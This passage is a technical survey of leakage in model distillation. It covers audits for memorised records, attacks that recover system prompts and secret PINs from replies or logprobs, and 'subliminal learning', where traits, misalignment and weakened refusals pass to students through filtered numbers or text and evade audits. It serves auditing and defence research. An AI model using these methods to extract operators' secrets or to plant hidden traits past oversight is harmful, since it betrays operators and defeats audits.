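Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, show how to run such a test on images. They gave 500 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and trained 32 models, including each of these images in the training data of half the models. One method distilled a student using synthetic images instead of private ones. The likelihood-ratio attack still found 43% of the mislabelled images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 100% without a defence. Differentially private training without distillation reduced this to 9%, with 90.4% accuracy compared with the student's 92.1%.

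For a model that stores facts about people or documents, the test could go like this:

1. Write about 1,000 unique records that resemble the private data, and give each an answer drawn at random from a long list. For a medical model, invent patients and draw their diagnoses from 1,000 codes. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends having the same pretrained model write the records.
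2. Toss a coin for each record and add the winners to the teacher's training data. Do this in the real training run, so that the result applies to the model you will use.
3. Check that the teacher recalls the planted answers. If it doesn't, the test can't tell you anything about the student. Repeating the records may fix this, but then the result applies to repeated records.
4. Make the soft labels or the student exactly as you would for release, without any planted records in the student's data. If the real student will train on some of the teacher's records, run a second version in which it gets soft labels for half of the planted records, and test it on the other half.
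5. Give the student each planted input and note the rank and probability of the right answer. With 500 planted records and 1,000 codes, guessing gets one right every two tests, and four or more right about once in 570 tests. Score the records that lost the coin toss too, in case the student favours certain codes.
6. Repeat with hard labels and with the top-k list you might return. As a control, swap soft labels among inputs that have the same top answer.
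7. If you will release the labels themselves, train students as an attacker would, with the teacher's architecture and starting weights and at several temperatures. Keep training after progress seems to stop. In one of the networks that Behrens and Zdeborová trained, accuracy on unseen records was only partial at first and then jumped to 100%.
8. Run a membership test on the student, with shadow models that go through the whole process from teacher to student.

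### How a leak can escape the test

If the student recalls none of 500 planted records, the true recall rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the student would recall 6,000 of a million equally exposed private records. Some real records may be more exposed than the planted ones, for example because the student's data contains near-copies of them. Jagielski and colleagues found that such duplicates increase the leak.

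Scoring by exact match can miss a leak completely. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to reply with one fixed refusal sentence whenever a request contained a trigger. None of the distilled students' answers contained that sentence, but a judge that accepted other wordings classified up to 85.5% of them as refusals.

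A student may also pick up what the teacher learned from the records without recalling any single record. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on questions from GPQA, a hard science test, and had it answer unrelated prompts. A small student trained on those answers improved from 26.3% to 31.3% on GPQA, while one with an ordinary teacher stayed at 26.3%. The gain amounts to only about ten questions and comes from a single training run. In image generators, *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) found that students memorised no individual training images, but their output as a whole was closer to the teacher's training set than to comparable images.

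Records can also enter after the teacher's training has ended. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied teachers that receive private records while scoring a student's own attempts. The student's loss on fixed reference answers gave little sign of those records, but its probabilities on newly sampled answers revealed which ones the teacher had received. Planting records only in the teacher's training data would not detect this leak, so a company that distils this way should also plant some in the material it gives the teacher during distillation.

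## Recovering hidden prompts from next-token probabilities

The operator of a language model can place hidden text, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's question. It may contain a password, a customer's details or instructions that the operator wants to keep from competitors. The model never trained on this text, so tests for memorised training data can't show whether the prompt leaks.

### Why hidden text changes the scores

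A language model computes the internal vector for the next token from all the tokens in its context, including those in the system prompt. A different system prompt therefore gives different logits, even if the most likely token stays the same.

Suppose two services run the toy model, one with the hidden instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and the other with "You work for a furniture shop". A user of each service types "The cat sat on the". The model's internal vector is (2, 1) for the assistant, as before, and (2.2, 0.6) for the shop.

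| Token | Probability, assistant | Probability, shop | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 84.2% | 81.9% | +0.03 |
| sofa | 11.4% | 15.0% | −0.27 |
| roof | 4.2% | 3.0% | +0.33 |
| carrot | 0.21% | 0.11% | +0.63 |

Under greedy decoding both services write "mat", so the text doesn't distinguish them. Someone who sees the probabilities for one answer, and knows what each instruction would produce, could tell the services apart by the probability of "mat" alone. With thousands of candidate prompts, many would give "mat" about the same probability, so that person would also need the probabilities of other tokens.

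*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a standard language model starts from random weights, the probability that two different prompts give it the same internal vector after training is zero. In principle, then, a full distribution can identify the whole prompt. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic. At 16 bits per number, the example service's internal vector holds 65,536 bits, and a prompt of 4,000 arbitrary tokens contains more than that, so some long prompts must share a vector. The proof also doesn't provide an efficient way to find the prompt, and the paper's algorithm needs the internal vectors at every position, which ordinary APIs don't return.

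Much of the information about words far back in a prompt is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao et al., 2024) replaced one word near the start of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared Llama-2's next-token probabilities before and after. Far past the replaced word, many of the bits storing the probabilities still differed, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence was close to zero because it depends mainly on the likely tokens. A changed bit may be only a rounding difference, so this alone doesn't show that anyone could recover the word.

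### Training a model to work backwards

Morris and colleagues tested recovery directly by training a second model, an inverter, to turn a single next-token distribution back into the prompt that produced it. They ran 2.33 million known prompts through Llama-2 7B and recorded all 32,000 next-token probabilities for each. They split each list of log probabilities into 42 pieces, fed the pieces to a small text model in place of words, and trained that model to write the prompt.

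On prompts it had not seen, the inverter got 27% exactly right for the base model and 23% for the chat version. Other attempts were close but got the details wrong, such as turning a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers kept only the largest probabilities and replaced the rest with a constant. BLEU measures the overlap between the recovered prompt and the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

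| Probabilities kept | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 |
| 32,000 (all) | 38.5 |

The 1,000 most likely tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, but using only those tokens lowered the score by nearly half. Using ten probabilities worked no better than using one, so a single top-20 list would probably reveal little about the prompt.

### Using the whole reply

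Nazir and colleagues gave the inverter distributions from up to 64 positions in the reply. This was practical because logits lie in a subspace, so about 4,200 numbers can replace the 32,000 at each position. Later positions help because the model often echoes its prompt as it writes. In one example, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear".

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained an inverter that needs no probabilities. It reads 64 text replies to the same hidden prompt. These are the percentages of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama-2 7B:

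| What the attacker uses | Chat model, general prompts | Chat model, code prompts | Base model, general prompts | Base model, code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 requests to repeat the prompt | 0 | 0 | 36.5 | 61.5 |
| One full distribution | 23.4 | 8.2 | 26.6 | 10.5 |
| 64 text replies | 21.1 | 16.9 | 41.0 | no figure |
| Distributions at 32 or 64 positions | 51.1 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 48.1 |

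Asking a model for its prompt can work better than recovering the prompt from its probabilities, depending on the model. A base model tends to repeat its context, so asking worked better than any inverter on code prompts. The chat model never repeated its prompt exactly when asked, but more than half of the prompts could still be recovered from its probabilities.

The table overstates the advantage of probabilities over text, because the text inverter was trained on 30,000 prompts and the others on about two million. It also overstates the danger to real system prompts, because most of the test prompts were short instructions. Nazir and colleagues tested their inverter on two collections of real system prompts using token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of the prompt's tokens recovered. The inverter scored 38% and 34%, compared with 89% on general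 prompts. Fine-tuning on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51% and 44%. Nazir and colleagues suggest that chat training discourages models from revealing system messages.

A competitor can copy an application without knowing the exact wording of its system prompt. Zhang and colleagues sent only four ordinary requests, such as asking the application to describe itself in 16 short sentences, and tried to recover a prompt with the same meaning as the original. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) use a single reply, but they search for any prompt that would produce a similar reply, which may not be the prompt the operator wrote.

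### A PIN in lists of random numbers

These methods reconstruct a prompt from replies to it. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, showed that a secret can also leak through answers to unrelated requests. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers between 0 and 9999.

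The attacker in this study sees only the text of the lists, but has a copy of the model's open weights and knows the wording of the system prompt apart from the PIN. The attack goes like this:

1. Put a candidate PIN into the system prompt on the local copy, and run an observed list through it to get the logprob of each token.
2. Average the logprobs over the list, and add up the averages for all the lists.
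3. Do the same for other candidates and choose the one with the highest total.

Scoring all 10,000 PINs on 20 lists would take 200,000 runs, so the researchers used a search that fully scored only about 250 to 320 promising candidates.

The two toy services show why the totals become informative. Suppose the user samples the next word repeatedly from the helpful assistant. Each "mat" adds 0.03 to the evidence for the assistant, each "roof" adds 0.33 and each "sofa" subtracts 0.27. The average gain is only 0.007 per draw, but the expected total grows in proportion to the number of draws, while the random variation grows only with its square root. The total still favours the wrong service about 27% of the time after 100 draws, but only about 3% of the time after 1,000.

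Identifying one of 10,000 equally likely PINs takes 13.3 bits, so each of 20 lists has to supply about two thirds of a bit. A list of ten random even numbers can contain up to 123 bits, so a bias too small for a reader to notice could supply that much.

Before trying to recover a PIN, Bhardwaj and colleagues discarded every list that contained it, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. The remaining lists show no obvious sign of the PIN, and the model could have written any of them with a different PIN in the prompt. They still leak information about the PIN because each list's probability depends on which PIN is in the prompt.

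The attack recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, using about 20 filtered lists for each. Guessing would almost certainly have recovered none. The right PIN was among the top five candidates for 36 of the 50, so an attacker allowed five attempts would have succeeded in 72% of cases.

The attack worked much less well on other models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. Scoring Qwen's lists with either of those models also worked less well than scoring them with Qwen, so an attacker needs the weights of the model that generated the lists. The leak also requires varied output. When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN, and a test to distinguish between four PINs and a prompt without a PIN did no better than chance.

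### Secrets in closed models

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) did not use model weights in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They placed known secrets in the context of eight commercial models, collected the models' answers to harmless requests, and trained a small model to predict the secret from the answers. In their best attack, they ask for 100 random four-digit numbers, guess the secret's first digit, then ask for 100 numbers beginning with that digit, and so on.

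This recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. Fixed requests recovered 44% from both that model and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing detectable about secrets of four or more digits. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended requests leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets.

The researchers' explanation is that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, and this avoidance reveals the number. Other numbers of the same length in the context, which the model wasn't told to protect, stayed at chance. The explanation is incomplete, because Claude Opus 4.6 avoided its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

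A stricter instruction can therefore make a secret easier to recover. For two-digit secrets on Claude Opus 4.6, the attack got 5% of digits right when the prompt contained only an instruction to keep the secret private, and 64% when it contained a long confidentiality policy. Guessing gets 10%. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers trained the attack on a third wording and did not retrain it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite on Qwen3-8B. Their test, which chose among four PINs and no PIN, was right 79% of the time with the usual instruction and 44% when the prompt included a warning about an audit for leaks. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. An operator can't assume that either result applies to another model.

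Removing the digits from a reply doesn't necessarily conceal a secret digit. In a test with real users' questions, Fairoze and colleagues deleted every digit from Claude Opus 4.6's replies and could still identify a one-digit secret 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. Secret words can also leak into stories. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the secret word "lighthouse" and wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Models told to actively hide the word tended to avoid subjects related to it, which was also detectable.

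### What each attacker needs

| Attack | Output from the target | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Morris | All probabilities at one position | The same for 2.33 million known prompts |
| Nazir | About as many logprobs as the width, at up to 64 positions | Similar data for about 2 million known prompts |
| Zhang | About 64 text replies | 64 replies to each of 30,000 known prompts |
| Bhardwaj | About 20 text replies | The weights, the prompt's wording and the secret's format |
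| Fairoze | One text reply per digit | The secret's length, and 200,000 replies with known secrets for four digits or 400,000 for eight |

Inverters that use probabilities are most practical against a hosted open-weight model, because the attacker can produce the training data on a private copy. For a closed model like the example service, collecting distributions at 16 positions for two million prompts would take nearly 7 billion calls, at 216 calls per distribution. Training on a different model works poorly. An inverter trained on Llama 2 reached a token F1 of only 38% on Mistral 7B, compared with 61% for the inverter that reads text. Nazir and colleagues note that removing logit bias blocks their attack.

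Attacks that use only text outputs have no such simple remedy. Morris and colleagues recommended returning only text at a temperature of zero, which stops a user from estimating probabilities by repeating one question. But the user can still ask different questions, and each answer depends on the same hidden prompt. *PromptKeeper* (2024) tests replies for signs of the system prompt and regenerates suspicious ones, but testing replies one at a time may miss evidence that accumulates across twenty of them.

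Hiding the probabilities therefore means an attacker needs more answers, but it doesn't make a secret in the context safe. In the toy example, one set of probabilities is enough to tell the two services apart, while reaching odds of 100 to 1 from sampled words takes about 630 draws on average. For a real four-digit PIN, a few answers may be enough. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, security guidance for developers, advises against treating the system prompt as a secret or keeping passwords in it. An application that needs to check a PIN can do so in ordinary code and give the model only the result.

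Short secrets in a known format are the most exposed, because an attacker can list every possibility. Personal details in free text have been harder to recover in tests so far. When Morris and colleagues put invented people's details into prompts for the chat model, their inverter recovered 84% of countries but only 6% of first names and 2% of surnames. Fairoze and colleagues tried to tell from Claude Opus 4.6's everyday writing which of 15 facts about a user were in its context. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, they detected 14% of the facts present, compared with 8% for a judge that looked only for facts stated in the text. That test covered one user profile, and the attacker had to know in advance which facts to look for.

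## Testing whether a model's traits pass through unrelated outputs

Lists of random numbers generated by a model can reveal a PIN in its prompt and can also pass on its traits. If the model has a preference or a harmful tendency, a second model trained on its lists may acquire it, even though the lists contain only numbers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect.

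### A preference in number sequences

Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Tell a language model in its system prompt that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short number sequences, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining replies, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
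4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

Fine-tuning on numbers could by itself change how a model answers questions about animals. Cloud and colleagues therefore compared the student with the original model and with a control student, trained on numbers that the original model wrote without the instruction. According to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the version published in Nature, students in tests with GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for control students.

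Students also became misaligned after training on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened when students trained on the teacher's step-by-step solutions to maths problems, filtered to keep only correct and harmless ones.

Cloud and colleagues looked for remaining hints of the trait in the data by reading many examples, asking language models to classify them, and showing a model examples in its prompt. None of these methods reliably found it. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5, so the signal seems to be specific to the model. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The abstract of the Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through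 hidden signals in data*, therefore covers base models that are "behaviourally matched" as well as identical.

### Logits that stand for nothing

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where the logits are easier to follow. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated that experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the digit outputs, but its three extra logits also changed because they depend on the same hidden layers.

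The student started from the teacher's initial weights and was trained only on images of random noise, to match the teacher's probabilities over the three extra outputs. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, with individual runs between 26% and 76%, compared with 10% for guessing. Hinton's student was trained without any 3s, but it was trained on other digits with the teacher's probabilities for all ten classes, while this student's training included no digits and none of those ten probabilities.

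### Why one step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains how traits can pass through unrelated outputs. If student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. The inputs can be anything, including noise.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a first-order derivation that shows why. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of slopes that describes how each extra logit responds to a small change in each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra logits have moved by about JΔ. The student is still at the starting point, so JΔ is also its error. With a squared-error loss, its first step is proportional to

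JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's step never points away from the teacher, because its inner product with the teacher's weight change is proportional to the square of the change in the teacher's logit. Suppose the teacher's training raised two weights by 0.2 and 0.1, and one extra logit has slopes of 1 and −3 with respect to those weights. The teacher's logit falls by 0.1. To lower its own logit, the student changes the two weights in proportion to −0.1 and 0.3. The first weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the second moves in the same direction by enough to outweigh it, and the inner product is −0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01, the square of −0.1. If the slopes were 1 and −2, the extra logit wouldn't change and the student would learn nothing from it.

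If the student starts with different weights from the teacher, its slopes also differ, and its error includes the difference between the two starting points. The expression is then no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative.

The theorem applies only to the first training step. The student's slopes change as it trains, so later steps could undo the first. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the movement, which could be too small to affect any answer.

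Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the alignment between the training gradient and the gradient for digit classification at every step. Following the training gradient also improved digit classification on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075, so they were nearly perpendicular. To test whether such a slight alignment mattered, the researchers removed the aligned part of the training gradient wherever the alignment was positive. Accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra logits as well as before. In this network, then, a very weak alignment, accumulated over many steps, accounts for nearly the whole effect. A milder defence, which kept the student's outputs close to its original ones early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49%.

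### Which weights have to match

The theorem shows that a shared start is enough for the first step. It doesn't show that the student needs one. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, gave different parts of the student new random weights before training:

| Part of the student with new random weights | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Above chance, if there are enough extra logits |
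| Weights that produce the extra logits | Much lower |
| Weights that produce the digit logits | Chance |

Each extra logit is a random projection of the teacher's last internal vector. A student that computes the same projections can recover the vector from these logits, regardless of how its hidden layers were initialized. It then needs the teacher's digit weights to turn the vector into a digit. The effect persisted even when the student was a convolutional network, which processes images quite differently.

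Students reached 83% accuracy with a single extra logit and a great many noise images, but with only 1,000 noise images per pass, accuracy levelled off at 29% however many extra logits there were. Very wide networks failed even with identical starting weights, because the output weights drifted during training.

Brockers and colleagues expect something similar in language models, where some tokens would act as the extra logits and others as the digits. But they tested only small image networks, and a language model's tokens all share one final layer.

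### Soft labels with the trait removed

Madl tested a related form of transfer in language models trained on soft labels. He removed one token, the name of a commercial entity that the teacher favoured, from the student's training loss. The student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level.

The toy model from the first section shows how a trait can pass through unrelated outputs. Suppose an instruction that favours "mat" moves the internal vector from (2, 1) to (2.2, 1.6). The logits of "sofa", "roof" and "carrot" become 3.3, 2.7 and −0.6. A student with the same last layer trains on these three tokens only, with "mat" deleted from the labels. The gaps between the three logits determine the internal vector, so a student that matches them also gives "mat" its new logit of 6, up from 5.

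Madl supports this explanation with an edit to the last layer. When he removed the overlap between the name's row and the rows of similar tokens, the leak nearly vanished, while random edits of the same size had no such effect. This route doesn't depend on shared initial weights. In the digit network, Madl could predict how much would transfer from the angle between the student's first step and the teacher's change (rank correlation 0.95). That check doesn't work for single-token preferences in language models, because they transfer through the overlap between rows instead.

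An API that returns only text blocks this route, since it hides the probabilities of the neighbouring tokens. It doesn't block subliminal learning in general, because Cloud's students trained on ordinary sampled text. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect doesn't depend on random sampling from the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) got their strongest transfer of a preference for cats when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, although a preference for eagles passed better at higher temperatures. Training on soft labels should need fewer examples than training on text, because sampled tokens are noisier, but these experiments don't show how many fewer.

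### Competing explanations in language models

The gradient argument doesn't explain how a list of numbers can carry a preference for owls. Researchers first looked for the answer in individual tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled because the last layer has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Raising the probability of "owl" would then also raise that of an unrelated token such as "087". A teacher model that favours owls would write "087" slightly more often than usual, and a student that learned to do the same would also favour "owl".

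Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still passed from teacher to student when they excluded entangled tokens. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. According to Brockers and colleagues, these are about 5% of the tokens and carry most of the signal. When Schrodi and colleagues left them out of the training loss, most of the transfer disappeared. This doesn't explain how a student turns the signal into a preference.

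Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that step. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. The researchers calculated the average shift that "You love cats" causes inside the teacher, and found that training on the teacher's numbers produced a similar shift in the student. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

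Their account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired preferences for the animals whose steering vectors most changed the original model's stated preference (correlation 0.75). Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer at all.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this. They found that students imitate a steering vector when one gave the teacher its preference, but not when a system prompt did. The results conflict partly because the two papers used different vectors for comparison. Hadley and Gultepe compared students with a vector taken from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the actual system prompt, which is the more relevant comparison. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single steering vector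 directly on numbers from prompted teachers, and it picked up no preference. That result is harder to reconcile with the claim that one vector explains most of the effect, at least for the two models they used.

Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the numbers reflect meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations and strengthen accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from accidental associations that teacher and student share, which would also explain why shuffling the numbers in each reply destroys it. Hadley and Gultepe tried only one kind of noise and acknowledge that it may not show what happens in ordinary models.

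### How much passes on

Whether a trait transfers depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred only with LoRA, and best at an intermediate rank. When they fine-tuned all the weights, it did not transfer. They concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA.

Feng, Springer and colleagues show in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that this conclusion came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. After training on the same 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time and a rank-1 student 87%. Full fine-tuning also transferred the trait when given 500,000 sequences. Plain gradient descent worked too with enough different examples, although Blank and colleagues had thought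 an adaptive optimiser was necessary. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which used steered teachers, reached the same conclusion about optimisers.

Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, even though they keep a student close to its original weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that accounts for many of the numbers at once, so a student that can't memorise the individual lists learns the preference instead. More complicated traits may behave differently. This is a practical problem for anyone releasing data, because the same file can be harmless to one customer and pass on a trait to another.

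To say how much of a trait passes, one can divide the student's change by the teacher's. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, did this for a safety-relevant trait. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by steering it, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained students on the answers. Control students trained on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The ratio is

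τ = (student − control student) / (steered teacher − unsteered teacher)

where each term is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the model complied with. Unsteered, Llama-2 complied with 1% and Qwen2.5 with 4%.

| Model | Steering | Steered teacher | Student | Control student | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.15 | 45 | 5 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Llama-2 7B | −0.20 | 94 | 25 | 2 | 0.25 |
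| Llama-2 7B | −0.25 | 97 | 33 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | 59 | 25 | 6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.20 | 83 | 41 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.25 | 92 | 60 | 6 | 0.61 |

Llama-2's students stayed safe until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while Qwen's steadily became less safe. The figures are rough because there were only 100 requests. The 25% in the second row could be from 17.5% to 34.3%, and that uncertainty alone puts the ratio between about 0.17 and 0.35.

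These answers were ordinary prose, and the researchers discarded only broken ones. A steered teacher may write with fewer warnings even on harmless subjects, so some of the transfer could be imitation of style. Steering in a random direction might also have made the students less safe, and König and colleagues list that as a control still to run.

### Transfer between model families

Later work seemed to contradict the finding that traits pass only between matched models. Draganov and colleagues told a Gemma model to love Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, then had it answer everyday questions. They filtered out every answer that mentioned the subject and used a language model, which was told the subject, to remove any that hinted at it. Models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers, an effect the researchers call phantom transfer.

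The difference lies in the data, because prose can carry associations that any model can recognise. In one dataset, a teacher told to love Catholicism was asked for a metaphor for homework and wrote "A thorny crown". According to Feng and colleagues, people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers. Some students also learned a related preference instead of the target, such as preferring Lenin after training on text from a teacher told to love Stalin. Faint associations could easily lead a different model to a related idea, which accidental quirks of Gemma's weights would be very unlikely to do.

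A model's traits therefore pass through unrelated outputs both as quirks that only a closely related model picks up and as faint meanings that any model can learn from. Numbers mostly carry the quirks, although Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between base models with numbers.

An outsider who copies a closed model usually can't start from its weights, so the first channel matters most inside the company that owns the model, for example when it trains a new version on an old one's outputs. It also matters for open-weight models and for companies that sell fine-tuning, such as OpenAI, whose service Cloud and colleagues used to train their GPT students.

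### What a fresh start leaves behind

Unlearning methods train a model to stop using an ability, such as knowledge of weapons, but a little more training usually brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a student trained on such a model's outputs would also have the hidden ability.

Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's full distributions, starting one from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students matched almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the English-only model.

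The result largely held when the teacher was a bilingual model that had gone through a standard unlearning method. Students with random starting weights took much longer to relearn Korean than the unlearned teacher did. The benefit was smaller where unlearning had worked poorly. In an arithmetic version, one method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the multiplication and division it was supposed to lose, and that teacher's student relearned them more easily.

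Even full distributions, then, can fail to pass on an ability that the teacher has but doesn't use. This fits the finding that unmatched students miss most model-specific signals. However, the student that relearned quickly already had Korean in its weights, so the result doesn't show whether a teacher's outputs could pass a suppressed ability to a student that started from the same weights as the teacher but never had the ability.

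For a company that distils a model after unlearning, starting from random weights is safer but takes a lot of compute. As a compromise that needs less, Lee and colleagues added noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repaired the model by distillation. At its strongest, this method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute.

### Reading a trait without training a student

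A trait can pass to a student even when an observer can't detect it. People found nothing in Cloud's number lists because they lack the weights that connect certain numbers with owls. Someone with those weights can do better. The PIN attack in the previous section scored lists under each candidate PIN, and the same scoring should work for candidate traits. Blank and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Adding a trait's steering vector to a model helped it predict text that the same model had generated with that trait, while vectors from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a method by Hu and colleagues that recovers the trait by searching for the system prompt that best explains the data.

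Someone can use the same scores to build a dataset that transmits a trait without mentioning it. Logit-linear selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that Feng and colleagues also tested, starts from existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It scores each pair by how much more a prompt such as "You really love owls" raises the logprob of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. If the prompt raises the preferred answer's logprob by 2 and the rejected answer's by 0.5, the pair scores 1.5. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs acquired the preference stated in the prompt.

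A more direct approach is to prompt the model about the trait and read the logprobs of its answer. Feng and colleagues gave students the beginning of an answer, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measured the probability that the next word was "cat", averaged over eight such openings. This probability rose before students began to name cats in sampled answers, and it sometimes rose in students that never named them. Logprobs are clearly better than sampling for detecting changes this small, provided that the API returns the logprob of the relevant word.

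The raised probability may show only that the subject is salient to the model, not that the model likes it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers told to hate owls or the colour crimson. These students almost never named either as a favourite (0% for owls and 3% for crimson, against 9% and 65% when the teacher loved them), yet they gave both words a higher logprob than the original model did. For cats, the sampled answers were misleading too. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, nearly as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%).

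Dispositions that don't show up as a preference for a particular word are even harder to detect. Madl's scan compares a student with its original model and flags tokens whose probability has risen unusually, which works when the trait is a preference for a name. He also trained teachers to agree with users' false statements, and removed words of agreement and correction from the loss. Students acquired about 63% of the tendency, and four kinds of audit missed it. The direct evidence that dispositions can be read from logprobs therefore comes mainly from planted preferences for a single word. It gives little reason to expect a list of logprobs to expose a harmful tendency that appears only in certain situations.

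With access to a student's weights, one can directly examine how training changed them. Amjith and colleagues projected each student's LoRA update onto the vocabulary to see which words it favoured, and identified nearly every student's trait.

### A test with matched and unmatched students

Researchers can train students from both the teacher's base model and an unrelated base model to find out whether the teacher's outputs pass on a trait, and through which channel.

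1. Choose a trait you can measure, and make two teachers from the same base model, one with the trait and one without. For a model you already suspect, use an earlier version as the second teacher.
2. Give both teachers the same prompts on unrelated subjects, and filter their replies in the same way. Generate several datasets per teacher with different random seeds, since Nief and colleagues found that the seed used for generation mattered more than the seed used for training.
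3. Train four kinds of student: matched and unmatched, each on data from either teacher.
4. As a check, train an unmatched student on unfiltered text that states the trait openly. If it doesn't acquire the trait even then, its failure to learn from the filtered data means nothing.
5. Repeat with low-rank LoRA and with full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate for each, and with as much data as a real user might collect. A single setup could give 3% where another gives 87%.
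6. Question the students both directly and on everyday subjects, with the same system prompt as in training and with others. In one of Nief's experiments, a student named wolves 98% of the time with the system prompt it had trained with, 13% with none and 1% with a different one.
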